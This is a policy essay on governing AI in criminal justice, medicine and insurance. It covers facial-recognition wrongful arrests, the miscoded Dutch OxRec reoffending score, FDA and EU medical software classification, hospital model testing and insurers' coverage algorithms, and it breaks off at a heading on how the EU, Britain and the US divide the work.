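In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. A detective then showed six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

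The photo line-up was not independent of the facial recognition match. The software searches for whoever looks most like the person in the image, so if it picks the wrong man, he will probably resemble the thief, and a witness is likely to make the same mistake. Checking where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have been a much better test. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a line-up that followed one without other evidence.

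By early 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested after such matches, most of them Black, a small number for a country the size of the United States. An error rate cannot be calculated, because defendants often do not learn that police used the software and nobody counts all the searches. There is also no good comparison with arrests that rely on human witnesses, who misidentify strangers too. Police may be right that the technology solves serious crimes, and the Home Office credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, but the Detroit detective could still have checked an alibi.

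### From classification to daily use

An agency following the Council on Criminal Justice framework would write its rules before buying the software, rather than after a lawsuit as Detroit did. For example, an American police department might want software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with its mugshots. This would be a substantial-risk system because it influences arrests. If the department had community support and good independent evidence that the software works, the framework's grid would recommend careful implementation.

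The department first negotiates a contract that requires the vendor to disclose known weaknesses, meet agreed accuracy standards and retest the system after every update. The vendor must also accept liability for errors and compensate the department if the system violates someone's civil rights. The department can end the contract because of poor performance, concerns about rights or for its own convenience. If the vendor refuses essential terms, the Council advises looking for another vendor or reconsidering whether to use AI at all.

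The department then runs a pilot of at least six months. It defines success before the pilot starts, compares the results with its existing practice and then formally decides whether to continue. Six months may be too short to reveal rare harms. If 1 search in 500 leads to a wrongful arrest and the department runs 300 searches, there is a 55% chance that the pilot will include no wrongful arrests. The department should therefore also count near misses, such as matches that detectives followed up and found to be wrong, because these are much more common.

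The framework then sets two levels of safeguards.

| Subject | Level 1, for every system | Level 2, added for substantial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Results of the pilot | Tests by experts independent of the vendor and the agency; a formal comparison with options that do not use AI |
| Rights | Collection of necessary data only; a new assessment before any new use of the data | Legal analysis, a human rights impact assessment and a way for people to challenge decisions |
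| Public | Plain notice of what the system does, what it costs and who is responsible | An advisory committee that includes people from affected communities |
| Staff | Training; a written reason for every decision to override the system | Continuing education; protection for whistleblowers |
| Monitoring | Error rates over time and between groups | Continuous analysis; complete decision logs for legal review and appeals |

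If a police department records only overrides, detectives have to explain why they rejected a facial recognition match but not why they accepted one. This could encourage them to accept matches, because doing so is less work. The department should ask for a reason either way, and the reason for acting on a match should include evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face.

Substantial-risk systems need a full reassessment every year, or sooner if the vendor makes a major update, the agency finds a new use for the system or problems appear. An AI feature that a vendor adds to an existing product counts as a new system. For tools already in use, the Council on Criminal Justice suggests asking whether the agency would approve them if someone proposed them today.

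The framework is voluntary, and following all of it would take more staff than many agencies have. Nearly half of America's local police departments employ fewer than ten full-time officers. They are unlikely to have a data scientist, and a vendor has little reason to accept unlimited liability for such a small sale. The Council asks what minimum expertise an agency should have before it adopts AI, and whether states or professional bodies should provide shared reviews or lists of approved vendors. Shared reviews seem the better idea, since 500 agencies don't each need to test the accuracy of the same software. Each department would still have to check its own practices, because even accurate software can contribute to a wrongful arrest if nobody checks the suspect's alibi.

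### A faulty reoffending score in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service used a risk score called OxRec for seven years without noticing that its software was wrong. OxRec estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend within two years. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year when advising prosecutors, judges and prisons. The justice ministry's inspectorate investigated it in 2025 and published the results in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

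The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people who were not in prison, so it set the risk too low for most prisoners and too high for the others. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both errors had existed since OxRec was introduced in 2018.

The service introduced other faults when it adapted the formula. The developers trained OxRec on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also applied it to suspects and to people whom courts had not sent to prison. The two countries defined 11 of the 13 factors differently. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch also counted volunteering and looking after children. The service did not ask about severe mental illness, and the software treated everyone as if they had none.

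To avoid discrimination, the service removed the question about whether someone had a migrant background. It kept the formula without retraining it and gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. This can produce a reasonable average for a whole population, but it gives every individual the wrong weight.

The inspectorate ran simulations with and without the faults. For reoffending of any kind, the faults put 14.4% of cases in too low a risk category and 6.7% in too high a one. For violent reoffending, the figures were 4.2% and 1.7%. If the same shares held for real cases, about 6,300 people a year would have had too low a risk rating for reoffending of any kind, and 2,900 too high a one. Because the simulations used possible combinations of answers instead of case files, the true numbers could be quite different. Nobody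 knows how many sentences the errors changed. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government said it could not reconstruct what probation officers would have advised with correct scores.

OxRec also used income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, both of which can stand in for ethnicity. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect weakens the case for keeping the score, because under the Dutch human rights institute's criteria, such a factor is acceptable only if it substantially improves the predictions, among other conditions.

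Human oversight was weak in the ways one would expect from the experiments on clinicians. Probation officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The software displayed OxRec's result immediately before they gave their final assessment, which agreed with it 78% of the time. They might have reached the same view without the score, so this figure does not show that they deferred to it. Having them give an assessment before seeing the score would have helped to settle the question.

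Transparency did not prevent the failure either. The formula and its weights were published in a scientific journal, and probation reports stated the score. But the error was in the service's own code, and the service had too few software tests to catch it. An inspector with access to the code found the error, which no defendant could have found from his own report.

OxRec's legal status is less clear than its errors. The system first appeared to be banned, because it predicts crime from profiles. The inspectorate concluded that it was high-risk instead, since a probation officer makes the final assessment, and that most of the AI Act's duties would apply to it from August 2030. The probation service argued that OxRec was not AI at all because it does not keep learning. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by four Dutch academics (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026), rejects that argument,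 since the Act does not require a system to learn after release. The paper treats it as a harder question whether OxRec's statistical method, which dates from the 1970s, counts as AI. People chose the factors and structure, and the computer calculated only the weights, but engineers call some equally simple spam filters machine learning.

The inspectorate decided that three other Dutch checklists, which estimate the risk from male sex offenders, are not AI because people wrote their scoring rules. The Act therefore does not cover them, although two have never been validated on Dutch offenders. A checklist that wrongly labels a man as dangerous does him the same harm however its scoring rules were made, so it would make more sense to regulate any scoring formula used in decisions about liberty.

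The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec in February 2026. Colleagues now check each other's assessments instead. The service plans to bring the tool back after repairs. The government has a fair reason to allow this, because unaided officers can also be inconsistent and biased. The service should first show that the repaired score does better than officers working without it.

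### General-purpose AI in police work

Inspectors could find OxRec's faults because it has 13 factors, a fixed formula and an outcome that courts record. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose AI removes the conditions that make such checks possible. Anyone who builds a tool for one task has to define the task, collect examples and measure errors. With a general-purpose model, an officer can skip these safety steps and start by typing a request.

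An evaluator can check the accuracy of a risk score against what happened later, but there is no single correct summary of a witness statement. A summary can mislead through what it omits even if every sentence is true. Bias is harder to measure in generated text than in a score because it may lie in the choice of words. For instance, a model might describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed". A model's explanations may also sound convincing without being true. Accountability weakens because an officer sees a fluent analysis instead of a number, and may find it persuasive whether or not it is right.

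Relins and Birks also doubt the usual remedies. Experts cannot evaluate a system properly without agreed criteria and earlier findings. To be sure that a summary of a 300-page file omits nothing important, a human reviewer must read the file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Restricting AI to low-stakes tasks may not help, because a routine summary can become important when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger.

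Their recommendations follow from this:

- separate rules for general-purpose AI, even when a vendor has packaged it as a tool for one task;
- a preference for narrow tools where these can do the job;
- a pause on operational use in policing until researchers have tested the models on specific police tasks;
- an independent regulator with the power to decide when the evidence is good enough.

Critics of how police forces adopt AI models accept that the possible benefits are real, including less paperwork and better detection of patterns across large numbers of records. They object to using the models first and collecting the evidence later, when forces have spent the money and staff have come to depend on the software.

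The argument is persuasive for open-ended analysis but too broad for some other tasks. A force that uses a general-purpose model only to label incident reports as involving domestic abuse or not can compare the labels with those of trained staff and calculate error rates for each ethnic group. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. A force can also measure the accuracy of summaries to some extent. Suppose it produces 10,000 summaries and checks a random 400, only 4% of them, against the full files. If 8 have a serious omission, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. People will disagree about what counts as serious, but a force can write a definition for one task and publish it.

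The dilemma about human review is also weaker when the reviewer already knows the facts. An officer checking a draft report of an arrest she made can notice a mistake without repeating any work. This is the best case for supervised use. Companies already sell software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. In Utah, one such program wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. That error was easy to notice, but an officer might well overlook a draft's claim that a suspect "reached for" his pocket when he had only looked down, and might later remember the event as the draft described it.

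The trial evidence does not support the main promise of AI report drafting, which is that it saves time. In *No man's hand* (2024), Ian Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports with or without AI drafts. Across 755 reports, the drafts did not make the officers significantly faster. Checking and editing may have used up the time saved, as Relins and Birks would predict, although the trial did not establish the reason. The trial covered only one department and used an older model. Drafts from newer models may need less correction, but a careful officer still has to read every line.

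The Council on Criminal Justice prefers rules for supervised use to a general pause. It recommends that every agency have a policy on which tasks staff may give to general-purpose tools and what information they may enter. A policy might, for example, let staff use the tools to draft routine letters but not to recommend whether to release someone. The responsible professional would review all AI text in official documents, disclose it and keep a record of the review. A California law that took effect in 2026 goes further for police reports. It requires officers to disclose the use of AI and departments to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can see whether the officer changed anything.

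A pause makes most sense for uses that inform decisions about liberty or a child's safety and whose results nobody can check without repeating the work. Meanwhile, researchers could test the models on closed cases, where mistakes harm no one, and police could run randomised trials of tasks such as drafting reports. Those trials should measure errors as well as time taken, because saving time does not justify putting a false statement before a court.

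## How the rules apply to hospitals, device makers and insurers

Medicine had strict rules about evidence long before hospitals used AI. A company cannot sell a new pacemaker to American hospitals until it has convinced the FDA that the device is safe and effective, whereas a police force can often buy software that no regulator has examined. Clinicians owe each patient a duty of care and can lose their licences for neglecting it. Unlike prosecutors and defendants, doctors and patients usually want the same result, so a hospital has more reason to care whether its software works.

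Withholding a useful tool can also kill patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a commercial alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The alert flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so about one flag in eight was correct.

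Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer and hospital group, had much better results with a deterioration alert it built itself. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) covered 19 of its hospitals, which switched the alert on at different times. Among patients whose scores reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the alert was running and 20.4% where it was not. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the alert. The study was not a randomised trial, so other improvements may explain some of the difference. Specially trained nurses also reviewed every alert remotely before calling the ward, and the software might have achieved little without them. Still, more patients would probably have died if a regulator had delayed this alert for a year, although closer scrutiny of the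 sepsis alert might have spared nurses thousands of false alarms.

### How regulators classify medical software

In the United States, a company works out the class of its software in four steps:

1. It checks whether the software is a medical device. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device unless a statute excludes it.
2. It looks for a matching category among the roughly 1,700 types of device that the FDA has already classified.
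3. It follows the rules for that category's class. Class I devices need only general controls, such as accurate labels and reports of injuries. Class II adds special controls for each type, such as particular performance tests, and the company must usually show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the product itself is safe and effective.
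4. If no comparable device exists, the software starts in class III whatever its risk. The company can then ask the FDA to create a new category in class I or II, which later products can join.

Most AI devices are in class II, where the FDA recently put software that flags possible heart conditions (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*). The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. Substantial equivalence makes approval quicker, but a company can get approval by matching an older product that nobody has shown to help patients.

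The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a different scheme for software in 2014. It places software in risk categories, with IV the riskiest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is to the patient's care. Software "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by spotting early signs of disease, and "informs" care if it only adds background or options.

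| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The scheme influenced how European officials interpret Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, though it is not law itself. Under Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

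The table applies the three schemes to the deterioration alert and to two versions of a tool that reads brain scans.

| Tool | US class | International category | EU class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves scans with a suspected stroke to the top of the radiologist's queue | II | III | IIb |
| Diagnoses the type of stroke so that doctors can choose a treatment | II if a suitable category exists or the FDA creates one; otherwise III | IV | III |
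| Deterioration alert | II | III | IIb |

The two brain-scan tools could use the same model. The second has a higher international category because it provides the diagnosis, while the first sorts a queue of scans that a radiologist will read anyway. A company can therefore lower its product's class by claiming that it does less, even if busy doctors treat the queue as a diagnosis.

The EU classes in the table follow official guidance, which is not binding. Read literally, Rule 11 could put the deterioration alert in class III, because a patient could die if a nurse decided to ignore him. But that reading would also put almost all intensive care software in class III, which would not help regulators set priorities. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the rule so that more software could qualify for a lower class.

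None of the three schemes takes into account how many patients a product affects. An alert used in 500 hospitals is in the same class as an identical one used in a single hospital, although a fault in the first could harm far more people before anyone noticed it.

### Decision support that is not a device

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient. In 2016 the US Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must pass four tests to qualify:

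1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

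Both brain-scan tools fail the first test. So does a deterioration alert that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, which the FDA gives as an example of a device. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis would still be a device if it used only single readings and written notes, because it would fail the third and fourth tests. The FDA reasons that people rely more on automated advice when they have to act fast, and that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to check it.

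Urgency alone can determine whether software needs FDA clearance. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test does not need clearance, but the same software does if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Software can recommend a course of care for chronic back pain without clearance, but not for back pain after an accident.

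The guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version, under which software that gave a risk score or a single recommendation was normally a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. This removes an incentive for companies to add bad alternatives to a sensible recommendation. But the company first judges whether other options are appropriate, and the FDA may never see the product.

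Transparency helps software pass the fourth test. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and what information about the patient is missing. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because the company does not tell doctors which parts of the record the software uses, how the cases varied by ethnicity and breast density, or what most influenced each suggestion. Companies therefore still have a reason to disclose much of the source information that federal certification rules will soon stop requiring.

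Even a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may follow bad advice, as clinicians did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The exclusion makes sense for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, which a doctor can check in a minute, but less sense for a statistical model with hundreds of inputs, even if the company documents it well.

According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, the day after it issued the first version of the new decision-support guidance. Companies still have to meet the legal standard for their device's class, but they have less official help working out what evidence they need.

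General-purpose AI does not fit these tests well, since the same chatbot could summarise a guideline and diagnose a stroke. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. A chatbot that explains a test result to a doctor would rank low on independence, while one that orders a drug would rank high. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but warns that a badly calibrated version could delay patients' access to useful products. The discussion paper creates no duties so far, but AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027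 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

### Hospitals' own models and administrative tools

Many hospitals build some of their own software. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), 48% of the hospitals that used predictive models had developed at least one themselves. Device law focuses on products that companies sell. The FDA has generally left hospitals alone when they build software only for their own patients, although the statute does not clearly exempt them. The EU permits the practice on conditions, which include having a quality management system and explaining why no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs.

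Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A middle course makes sense. A hospital can test its model on the patients it will serve and correct it within days, and Kaiser's alert shows how well that can work. But the people who built a model are poor judges of whether to switch it off, and a hospital with two data scientists has nobody else to ask. Independent review before use and a duty to report serious failures would address this problem without requiring a full application for every update.

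Congress excluded administrative software from US medical device law. The exclusion covers tools for billing, scheduling and managing patient populations, including those that analyse past insurance claims to predict how much care patients will use. It therefore seems to cover the care-management algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the algorithm helped decide who received extra nursing.

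Hospitals are adopting administrative tools quickly. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive models for billing rose by 19.9 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, and the share using them for scheduling by 14.3 points. Use of clinical models remained stable. A scheduling model can also harm patients. If it double-books people it expects to miss their appointments, those who do turn up will wait longer, and many of them may be poor patients who missed earlier appointments because they had no transport.

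### Insurers' coverage algorithms

Insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for treatment. The software is not a medical device, because its output concerns payment, but a patient who cannot afford the treatment will go without it if the insurer refuses to pay. In 2023 families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home. They allege that the company stopped paying when the estimated period ended, against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed.

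The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government funds mainly for people over 65. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to use each patient's circumstances to decide whether care is necessary. A plan may use an algorithm to help, but may not end someone's care based only on a predicted length of stay.

Several states have set limits for the insurers that they regulate.

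| State | In force since | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a licensed clinician may decide that care is medically unnecessary; software may not rely solely on data about groups |
| Texas | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of a denial |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity |

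These laws still let software approve claims without human review. It is sensible to regulate denials more strictly, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval costs the insurer some money.

State limits leave out many people. Most American workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law exempts these plans from state insurance rules. States also cannot regulate how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions.

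A required human review can also be very short. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said its system was a simple way to check claims for routine procedures and that the denials came after patients had received care. A law that only required a doctor's signature would not have stopped this. California's law is stronger because the reviewer must consider the patient's own records, but a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's logs to find out whether reviewers had done so.

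Appeals catch few mistakes. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals to authorise care in advance, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. So of every 1,000 refusals, the plans reversed about 96 at least in part, and nobody challenged about 880. The unchallenged refusals were probably correct more often, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, they would include more than twice as many mistakes as the appeals corrected. Regulators could estimate how many were wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unchallenged refusals.

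The federal government has also begun to use similar software. In January 2026 Medicare started a six-state trial in which technology companies screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must review any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to refuse too many requests.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes software that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in health insurance, and software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health care. A private insurer's software for rejecting claims does not clearly fit either entry.

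### The US anti-discrimination rule for clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers some software that device law does not. It forbids discrimination based on race, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals and many insurers. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools". The term includes paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools that assess whether care is medically necessary, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. The rule therefore covers an alert that a hospital built itself and can cover an algorithm that an insurer uses to decide coverage, but not billing software that has no effect on care.

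Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. This duty would cover a kidney-function formula that adjusts for race, but not a model that predicts costs from insurance claims without using race. Although the general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, hospitals and insurers don't have to look for it. Requiring them to compare results between groups would uncover more algorithmic bias, though it would cost more than checking a list of inputs.

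The rule still applies, but it may be little enforced. A federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity, and the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force. The American College of Radiology reported in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that the department had removed several online resources about compliance and that a reorganisation had made its enforcement plans less clear.

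Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination also comes from Title VI, and according to KFF, the department has since removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The department is therefore unlikely to pursue a hospital over a neutral tool that unintentionally harms Black patients. Ignoring the rule is less risky for a hospital than it was in 2024, although a later administration could investigate the hospital.

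### Voluntary accreditation guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), by Hussein, Zink and colleagues, summarises the guidance's main recommendations as risk-based management, teams from several disciplines, openness with patients, data protection and continuous monitoring.

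The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not need to follow it to be accredited. If the Joint Commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, few hospitals could afford to refuse, because Medicare accepts that accreditation as proof that a hospital meets most of Medicare's conditions for payment. The Joint Commission's inspectors already visit hospitals and could ask for test results, so no new agency would be needed. Some small hospitals would need help producing the results.

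### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures on testing come from an annual technology survey by the American Hospital Association. Hospitals report what proportion of their predictive models have been evaluated for accuracy and for bias on data from the hospital or its health system. Both teams in the table counted a hospital as testing its models if it answered "most" or "all", and excluded hospitals that don't use such models.

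| Study | Survey year | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | 62.6% | 45% | Not given |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | 70.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |

The two sets of figures for 2024 differ although they come from the same survey. Everson and colleagues used answers from 2,174 hospitals, 1,752 of which had predictive models. Huang and colleagues combined two years of data on 2,562 hospitals, excluded those with missing information and weighted the answers differently. Their three figures for 2024 are all 8 or 9% higher than the other team's. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that Huang and colleagues left out hospitals that did not know or did not answer, while Everson and colleagues counted these as not testing. If, of 100 hospitals with models, 66 test them, 27 do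 not and 7 do not know, the share that tests is 66% of all 100 but 71% of the 93 that gave a clear answer.

The rise between 2023 and 2024 is more convincing because the same team calculated both figures the same way. Even so, Everson and colleagues report that about a third of the hospitals with models in 2024 did none of the three checks on most of their models.

These figures probably overstate how common useful testing is. One person answers the survey for each hospital, nobody checks the answers, and about half of all hospitals do not respond. The researchers weight the results to correct for differences in size, location and ownership, but they cannot correct for the possibility that hospitals with good records are more likely to reply. "Evaluated for bias" could also mean anything from comparing error rates between ethnic groups to reading the vendor's brochure alongside data on local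 patients.

Independent hospitals test their models less than hospitals in larger health systems do. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), which used the 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues also found less testing at hospitals with low profit margins and at those that built no models themselves. These hospitals have fewer people who could run a test. They also use fewer models, which limits the harm from less testing. In Huang and colleagues' data, only 40% of independent hospitals had any predictive model, compared with 88% of hospitals in health systems.

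The share of surveyed hospitals that could not say who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. An increase this large suggests that the survey or the people answering it may have changed, but a hospital that does not know who developed a model cannot ask the developer how it was tested.

Some hospitals that do little testing are still adopting newer technology. Among hospitals that carried out none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in their electronic records. Among those that carried out all three, 40% were already using it and another 40% planned to start within a year. Hospitals that do more testing are therefore adopting the technology too, though some seem to be taking longer over it.

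### Whether hospital governance models work

Hussein and colleagues reviewed 29 documents with advice on governing AI in health care and found that the comprehensive ones are usually written for organizations with the staff and money of a large academic hospital. They therefore designed HAIRA, a maturity scale with five levels that covers seven areas, including choosing, testing and monitoring products. Level 1 suits a small practice that relies on its vendors, and Level 5 suits a leading research hospital.

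A hospital's level on this scale is the level of its weakest area. To reach Level 3, for example, it must have a named committee with decision-making power, its own tests of accuracy and fairness, and continuous monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital with an excellent committee and thorough tests but no monitoring remains at Level 2. This is a good rule because, with an average, the committee's high score could offset the lack of monitoring, even though nobody would notice a failing alert. But hospitals rate themselves, and the researchers have not shown that patients do better at hospitals with higher levels.

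SMART+ is at an even earlier stage. In *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), Kandikatla and Radeljić list five principles (safety, monitoring, accountability, reliability and transparency) and add privacy and security, data governance, fairness, and "guardrails", meaning limits on what a system may do. They apply these at every stage from setting objectives to maintenance. A system's risk depends on how much it influences a decision and how serious the consequences are, and high-risk systems need every control at its strictest. The framework is mainly for clinical research, although they also recommend it for finance and manufacturing. They claim that it "demonstrates risk mitigation" but report no hospital trial to support this. Conteh and colleagues' six-component framework is also only a proposal.

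Duke University's health system requires models to pass a series of checkpoints before and after clinicians begin to use them. The system covered 52 models when its designers described it in 2022. This shows that a large, wealthy hospital group can run such a process, but not that the process prevented any harm, because nobody compared Duke's patients with similar patients elsewhere.

Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that any governance framework improves outcomes, and call for randomised trials. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health organisations have asked the Department of Health and Human Services for support with governance and help in evaluating AI tools. A trial could also show the department whether such support works. The department could offer a free testing service to 100 small hospitals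 that use deterioration alerts, and choose at random which 50 receive it in the first year. Researchers would then compare how many deteriorating patients the alerts missed in the two sets of hospitals, how many false alarms nurses received, and whether the results differed between groups of patients. Counting committees and policies would be cheaper but would not show how well the alerts work, because a hospital can have both and still use an alert that misses most of its sepsis patients.

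## One general law or separate rules for each sector

One general law could put the same basic duties on companies that sell patient deterioration alerts to hospitals and companies that sell pretrial risk scores to courts. Separate sector rules work better in medicine, where expert regulators already exist, than in fields without them.

### The case for a general law

Sector rules protect people only in the fields that have them. No regulator examined OxRec before the Dutch probation service adopted it, although one would have examined a medical device, and nobody noticed for seven years that its formulas had been swapped. A general law can cover new tools from the start in fields without their own rules, before a scandal persuades the legislature to write some.

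A general law can also give people the same protection against similar harms. Under California's privacy rules, from January 2027, a nurse may be able to ask how a hospital chain's software reached its result if it rejects her for a job. A patient will usually have no such right if the same chain's software passes her over for extra nursing care, even though that decision may harm her more. This difference reflects the history of privacy law rather than the seriousness of the harms.

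The same software can also be used in more than one sector. A general-purpose model can summarise a witness statement for a detective and a discharge letter for a ward. If it tends to leave out important details, a police inspectorate and a medical regulator would each have to discover the fault separately, and they might both lack power over the company that trained the model. The EU's AI Act puts some duties directly on companies that train such models.

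European legislators chose a general law when they wrote the AI Act, as Colorado's did in 2024. Campaign groups often support this approach. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes taking medical devices out of the Act's main requirements, because the devices would still be labelled "high-risk" without the duties that give the label meaning.

A general law that covers every sector ends up with vague wording. Al-Maamari cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems, which put 18% in the AI Act's high-risk tier and 42% outside it, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study predates the final text of the Act, and later guidance should settle some of the unclear cases, but a company whose product is one of them can't plan its testing until it knows which rules apply.

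### The case for sector rules

Sector rules can be specific enough to test. A device regulator could require an alert to catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients with no more than three false alarms for each correct one. A general law could not apply those numbers to every system, because they would make no sense for facial recognition or mortgage lending. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards, most of which are late.

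Specialist regulators also know what to look for. American bank examiners got many lenders to test their models for bias, while the New York City agency that enforces the hiring law lacked expertise in both AI and discrimination.

Manufacturers mainly object to double regulation. A company that develops software to detect cancer in tissue samples must already prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale. The manufacturers' trade association, MedTech Europe, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a separate check of the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. It makes the same argument about glucose monitors, where it considers the risk to the patient inseparable from the device. This is persuasive for a monitor that gives wrong readings, which device law already treats as a failure, but less so for software that works badly for one ethnic group,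 since a product can have that fault and still perform well on average.

Some people who argue for sector rules mainly want fewer rules. A useful test is whether they propose a sector rule to replace each general duty they want to remove. MedTech Europe's stated position passes this test because it wants medical device law to cover the AI Act's requirements instead.

### How the EU, Britain and the United States divide the work

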